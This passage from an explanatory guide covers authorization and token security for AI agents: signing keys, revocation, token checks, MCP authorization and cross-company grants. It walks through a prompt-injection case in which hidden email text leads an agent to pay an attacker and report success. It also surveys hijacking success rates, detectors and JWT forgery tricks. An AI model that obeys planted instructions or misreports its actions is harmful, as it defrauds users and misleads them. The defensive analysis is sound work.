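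The broker needs at least its own user account, and preferably its own machine. Otherwise an agent that can run commands might be able to read the broker's memory or files. The company should also block the agent's other connections to these services, so that the agent can't bypass the broker with a token it finds elsewhere.

A broker collects many credentials in one place, which made Composio an attractive target. One company's broker should therefore hold only that company's credentials, preferably short-lived ones. A broker will also sign false claims unless it has rules for distinguishing them from real ones. Some credentials bypass the broker because they reach the model as ordinary data, such as the login links in Ana's mail, which the agent can open directly.

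### Hardware for the issuer's signing key

Anyone who steals the issuer's signing key can make tokens with any lifetime and tie them to any agent key, so the protections above fail. IR 8587 therefore sets stricter rules for signing keys than for tokens. The signing-key rules depend on a system's impact level, which is the US government's rating (low, moderate or high) of how much harm a security failure would cause.

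Galluzzo and Regenscheid's draft requires high-impact systems to use hardware security modules, which are tamper-resistant devices that store keys and sign with them internally. For moderate-impact systems, it also accepts security chips and enclaves built into a server, and confidential computing, which encrypts part of a computer's memory so the operating system can't read it. These alternatives cost less or run faster, but they expose more to attack. Low-impact systems may use software alone.

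The final version allows more choice. Biometric Update's *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems* reports that high-impact systems must still isolate their signing operations, but may do so with a protected execution environment or a remote signing service. The same article says that systems rated moderate impact or higher must keep keys in hardware or other isolated storage, and must never leave them on the servers, virtual machines or containers that use them. In MeriTalk's *CISA, NIST Finalize Cloud Identity Token Security Guidelines*, NIST describes the new rules as less prescriptive and more focused on security outcomes.

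Ana's company should choose the level of protection for its signing key by the most sensitive service that accepts tokens from its issuer. A key that signs tokens for expense claims needs stronger protection if it also signs tokens for payroll and the chief executive's mail.

Storing the signing key in hardware prevents an intruder from copying it, but an attacker who controls the login service can still request signatures, because the service must be able to request them. Once the company removes the attacker, they can't forge any more tokens, whereas an attacker with a copied key could keep forging them until services stopped accepting that key.

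### How long a signing key should last

The draft and the final version also set different limits on how long an issuer may use a signing key. The draft's limits depend on who shares the key. If a key that signs for several tenants (customers with their own separate parts of a cloud service) leaks, all of them are exposed. The final version bases its limits on impact level instead.

| System | Draft limit | Final limit, high impact | Final limit, moderate or low impact |
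|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud service, one key for several tenants | 30 days | 90 days | Less than a year |
| Cloud service, separate key for each tenant | 3 months | 90 days | Less than a year |
| The organisation's own premises | 1 year | 90 days | Less than a year |

The change tightens the limit for high-impact systems on an organisation's own premises. It loosens the limit for all keys that several tenants share, and for separate keys at moderate or low impact. The other limits stay about the same. A moderate-impact cloud service that shares one key between tenants may now use it about twelve times as long. This seems like a step back, because the damage from a stolen key depends on how many customers it exposes as well as how sensitive their data is. The final version calls for documented periods based on risk, so a provider with a shared key can still choose 30 days, and a customer can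 ask which period it chose.

Short lifetimes limit the damage from stolen keys, as they do for tokens. A thief who copies a 90-day key at a random moment can sign with it for 45 days on average before the issuer replaces it. In 2023, the hacking group Storm-0558 used a seven-year-old Microsoft key, which a 90-day limit would have retired years earlier.

### Replacing a signing key without an outage

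When an issuer changes signing keys, it lets the old and new keys overlap. Otherwise, every token signed just before the switch would fail, and services that had not yet fetched the new public key would reject the new tokens. Suppose Ana's company started using `key-2026-12` on 1 December, with a 90-day limit that ends on 1 March.

1. In late February, the issuer creates `key-2027-03` and publishes its public key next to the old one, but doesn't sign with it yet.
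2. It waits until all services have fetched the new list of keys. If they keep a copy for up to 24 hours, it waits at least a day.
3. By 1 March, it starts to sign with the new key and names that key in each token's header.
4. It keeps the old public key in the list until the last token signed with the old key has expired. For tokens like Ana's, that takes fifteen minutes, plus a margin for clocks that differ slightly.
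5. It removes the old public key from the list and destroys every copy of the private key, including backups.

Galluzzo and Regenscheid recommend automating this process, partly to reduce human error. They also suggest watching for tokens that refer to a retired key. If a token arrives in April with the retired key's ID, `key-2026-12`, in its header, either a program is misconfigured or someone has a copy of the old key.

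Automation isn't available everywhere. When *NIST IR 8587 (Initial Public Draft) analysis* (Łaskawiec, 2026) compared the NIST draft with Keycloak, a widely used open-source identity provider, automatic rotation of signing keys still seemed to be an open request in the project's backlog.

If a signing key is stolen, the issuer has to remove it from the list at once, without the usual overlap between old and new keys. This also invalidates every genuine token signed with the stolen key, so all agents need new ones. A service that keeps its copy of the list for 24 hours may still accept forged tokens for another day, so the company should know beforehand how to make each service fetch the list again immediately.

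### Why signed tokens are hard to revoke

The finance service can check Ana's token without contacting the issuer, so the check won't reveal that the issuer has cancelled it. The problem grows with each token derived from the same login. Ana's single approval may have produced tokens for the mail service, the finance service and the supplier, and the booking agent may have exchanged one of them for more. Galluzzo and Regenscheid say that revoking all of a user's access tokens in such a system is extremely complicated, if not technically impossible. Their draft still requires every connected system to be told when an identity token is revoked. According to Biometric Update, the final version acknowledges that system-wide revocation isn't always possible.

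Suppose the company wants to stop the expenses agent at 09:06, when its finance token has nine minutes left. It has several options:

| Method | How the finance service learns of it | When the token stops working | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse the refresh token | It doesn't | 09:15, at expiry | Frequent new tokens |
| Token Status List, fetched every five minutes | It downloads the issuer's list | By 09:11 | Regular downloads |
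| Introspection | It asks the issuer at every call | 09:06 | A query for every call |
| Shared security signals | The issuer sends it a message | Seconds after 09:06 | Both sides must support them |

**Refresh tokens.** When an access token expires, the program uses a refresh token to request a new one from the issuer, which can refuse. Galluzzo and Regenscheid value this because it lets the issuer cut off access without making every access token revocable. For a person in an interactive session, they want the refresh token to expire no later than the person's next required login. An agent that runs without a person has no required login, so they want extra controls, such as registered devices and detection of stolen tokens. Hardt's OAuth framework also lets the issuer replace the refresh token each time the program uses it. If a thief and the agent both try to use the same refresh token,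 the issuer can detect the theft on the second attempt.

With a **Token Status List**, the issuer gives each token a position in a list of bits and publishes the signed list. To revoke a token, the issuer changes the bit at that position. A list for a million tokens takes up only 125 kilobytes before compression. Services fetch the whole list, so the issuer doesn't learn which token they are checking. The method is much more useful for credentials that last for weeks than for very short-lived tokens. It adds little protection for a token that lasts five minutes if services fetch the list every five minutes.

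With **introspection**, the service asks the issuer whether a token is still active. Campbell and colleagues show how the reply can also include the certificate hash. Revocation takes effect at the next call, but the issuer has to answer a query for each call. If the issuer is down, the service must either refuse every call or accept tokens it can't check. Services often reduce the load by keeping answers for about a minute, which can delay revocation by up to that long. Introspection seems worthwhile for submitting a claim, which happens once per trip, but less so for opening hundreds of emails.

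**Shared security signals.** The issuer or a security tool sends a signed message to other services when something changes, for example when it ends Ana's session. The signal helps only if the receiving service subscribes to it and acts on it. According to Biometric Update, the final version of IR 8587 describes ways to share both revocation status and the end of a session. The draft also recommends considering Global Revocation, a proposed standard that lets a security tool ask an issuer to cancel all of a user's tokens at once.

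### Stopping an agent in the right order

At a NIST workshop in May 2026, participants warned that switching off a compromised agent's machine may not be enough, because agents have access to many connected services (ExecutiveGov, *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*). The attacker may have copied tokens to another computer, or another agent may already hold tokens that it obtained by exchange. The workshop's report lists credential revocation among the areas that need more attention.

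Cancelling access tokens first doesn't work well either, because the agent can immediately request new ones. The company should begin with the credentials from which the others come. For the expenses agent, it could proceed as follows:

1. Disable the agent's registration at the issuer, so that it gets no new tokens and can't exchange old ones.
2. Cancel its refresh tokens, including those from earlier trips.
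3. Delete its SPIRE rule, so that its certificate isn't renewed.
4. Revoke the remaining access tokens wherever services support this, starting with the mail service, and tell the supplier to cancel any it has issued.
5. Replace API keys and other secrets that the agent could read.

Help Net Security's *NIST and CISA finalize playbook to stop token theft and forgery* (2026) lists revoking access and responding to compromised keys among the tasks that cloud providers and customers must coordinate. If the login service runs in a provider's cloud, Ana's company can disable the agent without the provider's help, but only the provider can replace the signing key.

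With a broker, the company can stop the agent faster by setting the broker to refuse the agent's requests. The agent then loses access to every service at once, even those that can't revoke tokens. The five steps are still necessary in case someone has copied a credential from the broker or the agent has found one elsewhere.

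## Checking an agent's token at the receiving service and across organisations

Like revocation, a token's audience, expiry time and tie to an agent key work only if the receiving service checks them.

### Ten checks in order

Suppose the expenses agent submits Ana's claim for 412 euros at 09:07. The finance service should run ten checks on the agent's token before it considers the expense claim. If it skips a check, it will accept a forged or stolen token that the check would have caught, and its log won't show an error. The only trace will be an odd value among the accepted requests, so the service should record the main header entries and claims of every token it accepts, but not the token itself.

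| Check | What the finance service does | What can happen if it doesn't | Trace among accepted requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Algorithm | Compares "alg" with its own list, here only RS256 | An attacker sets "alg" to "none" and leaves out the signature | An algorithm the issuer never uses |
| 2. Issuer | Compares "iss" with the issuers in its settings | An attacker runs an issuer and signs a token for Ana | An unknown issuer, and a key download from an unknown address |
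| 3. Key | Looks up "kid" among the keys it accepts from this issuer | A key from a test system works on the real one | A retired key, or one from another environment |
| 4. Signature | Tests the signature with that key | Anyone can edit the claims and replace Ana with her manager | A token identifier missing from the issuer's own log |
| 5. Audience | Looks for its own address in "aud" | The supplier forwards a token that the agent sent it | Another service's address in "aud" |
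| 6. Times | Compares "exp", and "nbf" if present, with the clock | A token from an old log file works for years | Requests dated after the token's expiry |
| 7. Identifier | Looks up "jti" among revoked and used-up tokens | A revoked token keeps working | An identifier on the revocation list |
| 8. Actor | Checks that the agent in "client_id" or "act" may file claims for Ana | The company's calendar agent files claims | A program with no role in expenses, or no agent at all |
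| 9. Scope | Looks for `expenses.submit` | An agent that may only view claims submits one | An action without the matching scope |
| 10. Proof of possession | Matches the DPoP proof or certificate to the hash in the token | A copied token works from any computer | A token with a key hash but no proof |

The finance service can't trust anything in the token until it has verified the signature, so in the first three checks it only compares the token's entries with its own settings. Some early JWT libraries used whichever algorithm the token specified, which allowed two attacks. The JWT standard permits unsigned tokens with the algorithm "none", so an attacker could write any claims and leave out the signature. An attacker could also change RS256 to HS256, a message authentication code, and compute the code with the issuer's public key as the shared secret. The library would check the code with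 the same public key and accept it. A service can prevent this by accepting each key with only one algorithm. Galluzzo and Regenscheid require recipients to verify that a key's algorithm and size match its expected use.

When developers skip the signature check, it is usually by accident. Many libraries have one function that decodes a token and another that also verifies it, and a service that uses the first still works in tests with genuine tokens.

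Expired tokens are common, but a wrong or missing audience suggests a misconfigured program or a redirected token. Galluzzo and Regenscheid want the service to raise a security alert immediately when the audience check fails. The time check needs a small allowance because clocks differ. An allowance of three minutes hardly matters for a one-hour token but makes a five-minute token last 60% longer. Ana's token has to work for several calls, so the identifier check can detect that it has been revoked but not that someone is reusing it. In the last check, the service must refuse a key-bound token that arrives without a proof, because otherwise a thief could use a stolen token by leaving the proof out.

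The company can test all of these checks with ten tokens, each valid except for one fault. The finance service should reject every one, and the test is worth repeating after each software update. A gateway in front of the service could run the checks, but Galluzzo and Regenscheid want services to evaluate tokens at the lowest level of use, such as the application or the data. Checking there also helps against an intruder who has already got past the gateway.

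### What every token must contain

A service can only check what the issuer put in the token. The draft of IR 8587 requires eight items:

1. an identifier for the issuer
2. an identifier for the subject or the client
3. an identifier for the audience
4. the time of issue
5. a period of validity
6. a unique identifier or nonce
7. the time of the last primary authentication, such as Ana's login
8. a signature or message authentication code that covers the whole token, with an identifier for the key

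Ana's token has all eight items. The list doesn't include the scope, though the draft separately requires issuers to keep scopes to a minimum and services to confirm them. The second item requires only a subject or a client identifier, so a token that names Ana but not her agent would satisfy that item. A company with agents should therefore add the actor to its own list. It can do this in the documentation that Galluzzo and Regenscheid already require, which covers every type of token an organisation accepts and its mandatory contents.

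The login time is useful with agents. If the agent obtained its token with a refresh token from yesterday, "exp" looks fresh, but "auth_time" shows that Ana last logged in a day ago. The finance service could accept that for a taxi receipt and require a new login for a large claim.

### Keeping each signing key in its own segment

The third check is needed because a genuine key from the right company can still be the wrong key. Ana's company probably has a test version of its login service, with a signing key that developers can read. If the finance service accepted that key, any developer could sign a token for the chief executive. Storm-0558 succeeded because this check failed and Microsoft's mail system accepted a consumer key for government mailboxes.

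Galluzzo and Regenscheid require organisations to limit each signing key to the smallest reasonable segment, such as one customer or a small set of customers, and to make sure the key doesn't work outside it.

The simplest way for Ana's company to do this is to give the test and production systems different issuer identifiers and publish their keys at different addresses. The finance service then fetches only the production keys. If both sets have to share an address, the service needs a rule that links each key to its segment, and someone has to check that the software library enforces it.

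### Tokens for MCP servers

Agents often reach tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports over 400 million downloads a month of MCP's software kits, a fourfold increase this year. If Ana's company places an MCP server in front of the finance service, with a tool for submitting claims, that server becomes the receiving service for the agent's token.

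The current rules are in the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), part of the 28 July revision. The expenses agent would connect roughly as follows.

1. The agent's program calls the MCP server without a token. The server refuses and replies with the address of a document about itself, ideally along with the scope the program needs.
2. The program reads the document, which names the issuer that the server trusts.
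3. The program records the issuer's identifier and sends Ana's browser there. The request has a "resource" parameter with the MCP server's address.
4. Ana approves, and her browser returns with a code and usually the issuer's identifier. The program compares this with the identifier it recorded, then trades the code for a token.
5. The program attaches the token to every call, and the MCP server must confirm that the issuer meant the token for it.

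The comparison in step 4 prevents a mix-up attack, in which someone who controls one issuer gets the program to send that issuer a code from an honest one. Issuers don't have to include their identifier yet, but according to the specification, a later revision is expected to require it.

Step 5 depends on the issuer. The program must always send the "resource" parameter, but according to the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026), this ties a token to one server only if the issuer supports the parameter. If the issuer ignores it, the MCP server must verify in another way that the token is meant for that server, or refuse the token.

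The MCP server must not pass the agent's token on to the finance service. It needs a separate token from the issuer that the finance service trusts, and it could get one through token exchange. If it forwarded the first token, the finance service would have to accept tokens meant for the MCP server. Anyone with such a token could then call the finance service directly and bypass any limits that the MCP server applies.

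Some MCP servers are proxies for another company's service and use a single client identifier there for all their users. Once Ana has approved the proxy, the other company's issuer may skip the approval step on later requests. An attacker can then register a program with the proxy and get Ana to click a link that makes her browser deliver an authorization code to the attacker. To avoid being used as a confused deputy in this way, the proxy must obtain Ana's consent for each dynamically registered program before it forwards her request.

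Permissions can also build up. If the agent's token lacks a scope that a call needs, the server should refuse the call and list the required scopes. The program then requests a new token with those scopes and all the ones it requested before, to keep access it still needs. After a long task, the agent may hold one token with every permission it needed during it. It would be safer to start the next task with a new, narrow token.

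The July revision also removed the protocol's sessions, according to the Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026). A server has to rely on the token in each request and can't treat a session identifier as proof of who is calling. But authorization remains optional in MCP, and servers that run on the user's computer and communicate through standard input and output should take credentials from their environment instead. If a supplier says its product uses MCP, Ana's company still has to find out whether the product checks tokens.

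### How MCP clients register

Before step 3, the agent's program needs a client identifier that the issuer recognises. The Model Context Protocol's *Client Registration* (2026) recommends that programs first use an identifier from an earlier registration, if they have one. Ana's company can do this for the expenses agent because it runs both the agent and the issuer.

The next choice is a Client ID Metadata Document, which suits programs and servers with no earlier relationship. The program's identifier is a web address, such as `https://agent.example/client.json`, where its developer publishes a short file. The file must contain the same address, the program's name and the addresses the issuer may send Ana's browser back to. The issuer fetches the file and checks that the request matches it. Under the Model Context Protocol proposal for this method, an open server can accept any such program,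 while a protected server accepts only programs from domains it trusts.

This proves that the program's details come from whoever controls the domain, but it doesn't show that the program is safe. The proof is also weaker for programs on Ana's laptop. They often receive the browser's reply at `localhost`, an address that means "this computer", so a malicious program there can use another program's identifier. The specification recommends that issuers show an extra warning in such cases.

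Dynamic registration, in which a program automatically requests a new identifier from the issuer, is now deprecated and remains only for older issuers. If nothing else works, the program asks the user to enter the details.

### Trading one company's token for another's

So far the supplier has accepted tokens from the issuer at Ana's company. If it has its own issuer, the expenses agent needs a token from there. Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell (2026), in *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant*, describe a method for companies that already accept each other's logins. It requires the supplier to let Ana log in through her employer, and it works like this:

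1. Ana logs in to the expenses agent, and its program receives an identity token from her company's issuer.
2. The program sends the identity token back to that issuer and requests a grant for the supplier.
3. The company's issuer checks its policy and signs the grant.
4. The program sends the grant to the supplier's issuer and authenticates with the credential it has registered there.
5. The supplier's issuer checks the grant and finds Ana's account, or creates one if its policy allows. It decides which of the requested scopes to permit and issues its own access token.
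6. The program calls the invoice service with that token.

The grant itself might contain these entries:

```
Header:
{ "typ": "oauth-id-jag+jwt", "alg": "RS256", "kid": "key-2026-12" }

Claims:
{
  "iss": "https://login.example.com/",
  "sub": "5ba552d67",
  "aud": "https://login.supplier.example/",
  "client_id": "example-expenses-agent",
  "resource": "https://invoices.supplier.example/",
  "scope": "invoices.read",
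  "iat": 1796115900,
  "exp": 1796116200,
  "jti": "4d02b9e6f1"
}
```

The audience is the supplier's issuer, so the grant doesn't work at the invoice service. The "client_id" is the agent's identifier at the supplier, and the supplier's issuer must reject the grant if a different program presents it. To get data from an airline, the booking agent needs a separate grant from an issuer that the airline trusts.

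The Model Context Protocol project adopted this method for companies in June 2026. An administrator approves an MCP server once, and employees get access according to their groups and roles, without a consent screen for each server. Okta was the first identity provider to support it. Anthropic added it to Claude, Microsoft added it to Visual Studio Code, and seven makers of MCP servers, including Atlassian, Figma and Linear, also support it. Removing the consent screens spares Ana a long series of prompts that she would probably stop reading, but she may then not know which services her agent can reach.

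The draft lets a program send a token about the actor but doesn't define how the issuer should check that token or whether the grant should contain an "act" claim. So if the expenses agent starts a subagent, the supplier may see only the registered program. Parecki and colleagues warn against treating the client's identity as a substitute for the actor's.

The other gap is the lifetime of the supplier's token. In the draft's examples, a grant lasts only minutes, but the access token obtained with it lasts 24 hours. If Ana's company disabled the agent at 09:06, the agent would get no new grants, but its token for the supplier could work until the next morning. The draft discourages refresh tokens at the supplier so that the agent has to return to the company's issuer, but this gives the company little control if the access token lasts a day.

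This method is a special case of identity chaining, which *OAuth Identity and Authorization Chaining Across Domains* (Schwenkschuster, Kasselman and colleagues, 2026) defines. A program exchanges a token at its own issuer for a signed grant, then exchanges the grant for an access token at the other organisation's issuer. Identity chaining doesn't have to start from a person's login, so it could also suit an agent that works for the company as a whole. By August 2026 the specification was in the queue for publication as an IETF standard.

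### Workload identity federation with cloud providers

The large cloud providers offer a similar exchange for programs, called workload identity federation. If Ana's agent runs on the company's own servers and stores receipts with a cloud provider, it can send the provider a token from the company's issuer or from SPIRE and receive a cloud credential that usually lasts about an hour. The agent then doesn't need to keep a long-lived cloud key in its settings, where it could be stolen.

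An administrator writes a rule that names the issuer, the audience and the programs that may use a particular cloud account. The usual mistake is to make the rule too broad. Some issuers, such as the one that signs tokens for automated jobs on GitHub, serve thousands of companies. If the rule accepts every token from that issuer, a stranger with a GitHub account can get a valid token and enter the company's cloud storage. The token's signature, issuer and audience would all be correct, so only a check of its subject, which identifies the program, would stop the stranger.

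The cloud credential normally represents the program, not Ana. If the storage service needs to identify whose receipts the agent is opening, the company has to pass that information separately.

### What a trust agreement must settle about agents

Galluzzo and Regenscheid want trust agreements between organisations to cover the scope of signing keys and the security controls for tokens. They also require cloud providers to tell customers how far and by what methods they can revoke tokens. An agreement for employee logins probably leaves open several matters that agents raise. Ana's company and the supplier could settle them like this:

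| Matter | Possible term |
|---|---|
| Permitted agents | Only the expenses agent, and only for employees with a recent booking |
| Identification | Every token names the agent, and an "act" claim names any subagent |
| Further delegation | The booking agent may call the supplier's own services but no third company |
| Token lifetime | Fifteen minutes at most, on both sides |
| Stolen signing key | The company informs the supplier within an hour, and the supplier stops accepting the key at once |
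| Compromised agent | Each side has a contact on duty who can cancel tokens within ten minutes |
| Records | Both sides keep logs for a year with a common transaction number |
| Losses | The company pays for what its agent does with a valid token, and the supplier pays if it accepted a token it should have refused |

The last term will probably be the hardest to negotiate. If a malicious email led the expenses agent to cancel another hotel booking, every check at the supplier would pass, and the company would have to pay for a mistake that neither side's identity system could detect. A supplier that wants the business might agree to confirm cancellations with Ana.

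### Signed web requests from unknown agents

Ana's personal agent may visit hundreds of travel sites that have no agreement with its operator. Sites have long identified such visitors by network address or by the name a program sends with each request, which any program can copy. Web Bot Auth offers better evidence of identity by using HTTP Message Signatures, an IETF standard for signing parts of a web request.

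1. The agent's operator publishes a public key at a standard address on its own domain.
2. The agent's program signs the name of the site it is visiting, the location of the operator's key and a short period of validity.
3. The site fetches the key and tests the signature.
4. The site decides what to allow this operator's agents to do.

The signature proves that someone with the operator's key signed the request. It doesn't identify Ana or show that she wanted the agent to visit the site. The basic signature also doesn't cover the page address or the contents of a form. A thief who copies it can therefore attach it to another request to the same site until it expires, unless the site rejects signatures it has already seen.

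Cloudflare developed the method, and an IETF working group is turning it into a standard. Cloudflare and Amazon can check the signatures for websites that use their protection services, and OpenAI signs its ChatGPT agent's requests.

### Signed payment mandates

Before a hotel takes Ana's money, it needs evidence that she authorised the purchase, as well as the operator's identity. In Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), that evidence consists of signed statements called mandates. The version that Google launched in September 2025 has three kinds. An intent mandate sets limits for purchases when Ana isn't present, such as a room in Lisbon for under 150 euros a night. If she is present, she signs a cart mandate with the exact items and price. A payment mandate shows the card network and the bank that an agent took part.

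A cart mandate proves that someone with Ana's key approved this purchase at this price, which is much more specific than the scope of an ordinary access token. An intent mandate is weaker evidence because the agent still chooses the hotel, and a misled model can choose a bad one within the limits. Google named more than 60 partners at the protocol's launch, including Mastercard, PayPal and American Express, but their support doesn't mean that many customers pay this way.

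Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, announced a month later, is mainly meant to help merchants distinguish approved shopping agents from malicious bots. Visa vets the agents, and merchants check their signed requests much as they do with Web Bot Auth. The signature shows whether the agent is browsing or ready to pay, and the agent can add details that let the merchant recognise a returning customer. A valid signature proves that the agent belongs to Visa's programme, but by itself it is weaker evidence that Ana approved the price than a cart mandate is. Visa developed the protocol with Cloudflare and named Microsoft, Shopify and Stripe among the companies that gave early feedback.

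### Who decides which agents get in

Critics object that these schemes could let a few companies decide which agents may use the web. Anyone can create a key and sign requests, but the signature is useful only if sites trust the signer. Most small sites won't assess thousands of operators themselves and will probably use the default list from their protection service or card network. Cloudflare serves about a fifth of all websites, so an agent missing from its list could lose access to much of the web without any of those sites deciding to exclude it. A large AI company can easily get its agent approved, but someone who runs an open-source agent at home may find this much harder. Some of the companies that keep the lists also sell services for agents.

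Supporters can reply that the signature method is open and that operators keep their keys on their own domains, so any site can check signatures and make its own list. They can add that blocking by network address already favours large operators, whose addresses are well known. These are good arguments for signing requests, but the objection is about the lists. The risk is greater in Visa's scheme, where approval by one company is part of the design, than in Web Bot Auth, where the risk comes from sites relying on a few large providers.

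A site can avoid some of this dependence by asking for more evidence only when more is at stake. The supplier could let any agent search for hotels at a moderate rate, require a signature from agents that make many requests, and require a cart mandate for a booking. Ana's home-built agent could then compare prices without anyone's approval, and she would have to sign only for the booking.

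## Limiting what an agent can do with a valid token

A request can pass every check at the finance service and still result in a payment to the wrong person. Suppose the claim form has a field for the account to be reimbursed. An attacker who has broken into the hotel's mail system sends Ana her genuine receipt for 412 euros, but adds an account number and an instruction for automated assistants to use it for the reimbursement, in white text on a white background.

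1. The agent's program opens the email and extracts all the text, including the line Ana can't see.
2. It sends this text to the model, along with Ana's request and the list of tools.
3. The model treats the line as an instruction and proposes a claim for 412 euros with the attacker's account as the payee.
4. The program attaches Ana's finance token, signs a DPoP proof and sends the claim.
5. The finance service runs its ten checks, finds nothing wrong with the token or the proof, and accepts the claim.

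The agent then tells Ana that it has filed her expenses. Even a token limited to the Lisbon trip and 450 euros would allow this claim.

### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

The hidden line is a type of prompt injection that NIST calls agent hijacking. It works because the model receives Ana's request and the stranger's email as one stretch of text. Developers train models to prioritize the user's instructions over text from tools, which makes the attack less likely to succeed but doesn't rule it out.

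The agent is also a confused deputy. In the case that gave the problem its name, a compiler had permission to write to a billing file. A user without that permission told the compiler to write its debugging output to that file, and the compiler overwrote the billing data. The classic remedy is for the requester to supply the authority for each action. The compiler would then have tried to open the file with the user's rights and failed. This remedy is hard to apply to Ana's agent, because the attacker never makes a separate request that a service could refuse. The agent uses Ana's authority for whatever the model proposes after reading the email. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path*, a researcher at the security firm Ox Security says that "the agent already has the permissions it needs" and that attackers only have to persuade it to use them.

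Neither a signature nor sender constraint helps here, because the rightful program is using its own token. Even if the DPoP proof covered the whole claim, the program would sign the attacker's account number. A signature on the email would also be valid, because the email came from the hotel's own system.

Malicious instructions can also come from a tool. Ox Security found prompt injection or poisoned tool descriptions in 22% of the MCP servers it had flagged as suspicious. The OpenID Foundation's *Response to NIST Request for Information* (2026) describes servers that seem harmless at first and change their behaviour later, so reviewing a tool once isn't enough.

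### How often hijacking succeeds

In NIST's early 2025 tests of one leading model, the strongest known attack succeeded 11% of the time and a new one succeeded 81% of the time. The best models now resist attacks much better, but the success rate depends on how hard the attacker tries.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) is the largest public study of 2026. In a competition with $40,000 in prizes, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models. An attempt usually counted as a success only if the agent took the harmful action and its final answer gave no sign of it. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attempts succeeded 4.82% of the time against agents that call tools, as Ana's does, which was more often than against coding agents or agents that operate a screen. The attackers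 could see the conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, so Dziemian and colleagues regard the rates as an upper bound for attacks in a single turn. Participants still hijacked the most resistant model in 13 of 37 scenarios.

Those models are now about a year old. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers newer ones, using test items that the company keeps private so developers can't train on them. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, attackers compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon in 2.3% of cases within 15 attacks, and Nvidia's open model Nemotron 3.5 Super VL in 94.3%.

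Argon did much worse against a more persistent attacker. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) tested it in 100 scenarios against AI attackers that revised their text after each failure. It withstood 150 tries in 87 scenarios, but 320 tries in only 66. Three open models resisted in one scenario each. The researchers switched off Google's defences outside the model. The attackers aimed for harmless but unrelated actions, which a model has less reason to refuse than a theft.

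Repeated attempts make a prompt injection more likely to succeed, but by less than if each attempt were independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports success rates of 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for a hundred. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, a hundred would succeed 99% of the time. The model therefore seems to resist nearly every attempt in some cases and fail quickly in others. An attacker who emails Ana can't see her agent's responses, but may be able to rent the same model and practise on it first.

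A changed payee is also harder to resist than many test attacks because it differs so little from what Ana asked for. *On Task, Off Track* (2026) compares attacks that have a fixed goal with attacks whose goal stays close to the user's task. These are some of its success rates within three tries on AgentDojo, a common set of test tasks:

| Model | Fixed goal | Harmful goal close to the task | Incorrect result close to the task |
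|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.5% | 2.8% | 7.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 1.5% | 4.1% | 10.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.3% | 5.7% | 32.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 5.9% | 8.3% | 32.2% |

Low success rates still matter because an attacker can easily send many emails. If 1% of attempts succeed and an attacker emails 2,000 employees who use such an agent, the attacker can expect 20 false payments, or 8,240 euros at 412 euros each.

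A company could scan incoming text for injections before the model reads it. In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested detectors on pairs of web pages that were identical except that one contained an injection. Most of the injections came from real websites. GPT-6 Astra, the best general model, wrongly flagged 14 to 15% of harmless pages. At that rate, it would flag more than 40 of 300 ordinary emails. A small detector trained for the purpose wrongly flagged 1 to 7%. Chen and colleagues also found that some models recognise an injection when asked to look for one, yet follow the same injection during a task. The injections succeeded only a few percent of the time as written, but 79% of the time on average after the researchers adapted them to the agent.

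### Controls outside the model

AWS's *Four security principles for agentic AI systems* argues that a company should enforce its limits outside the model, because planted text can override an instruction to behave. AWS sells software for this, but the hijacking rates support the argument. Here is how five controls would fare against the changed payee and two other attacks:

| Control | Changed payee | Invented extra night within the 450-euro limit | Ana's private mail sent to an outsider |
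|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions fixed before the agent reads mail | Stops it if they name the payee | Doesn't stop it | Stops it if they name the recipients |
| Policy engine | Stops it if a rule covers the payee | Stops it only with access to the hotel's records | Can restrict recipients, but hardly the text |
| Data tracking | Stops it, because the account number came from an email | Doesn't stop it, because the amount has to come from the invoice | Stops it if the mail has a "private" label |
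| Amount and rate limits | Limit the loss to 450 euros | Limit the loss to 450 euros | Limit the number of messages |
| Ana's approval | Stops it if she checks the account | Stops it if she reads the claim | Stops it if she reads the message |

The company can fix the agent's permissions when Ana makes her request at 09:00, before the agent has read anything from a stranger. It can allow the agent only what the task requires, which is to search mail from the week of the trip, request one invoice, and file one claim of up to 450 euros to Ana's payroll account. Nothing in the email can then widen these permissions. If the agent needs more, SpruceID suggests that it ask a person or another authorised agent, in a request the recipient can judge without knowing the rest of the task.

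### A policy decision for every call

A policy engine is a program that approves or refuses each action according to written rules. The credential broker, which already holds the agent's tokens, is a good place to enforce its decisions. Before the broker sends the claim, it describes the claim to the engine and waits for an answer. NIST mentions AuthZEN, an OpenID Foundation specification that gives this exchange a standard form. A request and its answer might look like this:

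```
Request:
{
  "subject": { "type": "user", "id": "5ba552d67" },
  "action": { "name": "submit_claim" },
  "resource": {
    "type": "expense_claim",
    "id": "claim-2217",
    "properties": { "amount": "412.00", "payee": "account-8841" }
  },
  "context": { "agent": "expenses-agent" }
}

Answer:
{ "decision": false }
```

AuthZEN standardises the question and the answer, so a company can change its policy engine without rewriting every service. It leaves the rules themselves to the engine. In Cedar, the open-source policy language that AWS uses, the rule that stops the changed payee could be:

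```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"submit_claim", resource)
unless { resource.payee == principal.payroll_account };
```

The engine gives the same answer however persuasive the email was, because it never reads the email. It compares the payee in the actual claim with the account in Ana's personnel record. If the engine relied on the model's description of the claim instead, a hijacked model could describe it falsely.

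The rule works only if somebody thought of it in advance and the company has a reliable record to compare with. It would also fail if the agent could change Ana's payroll account, since the attacker could then write text telling the agent to make that change first. The company should not let the agent change payroll accounts at all.

### Tracking where data came from

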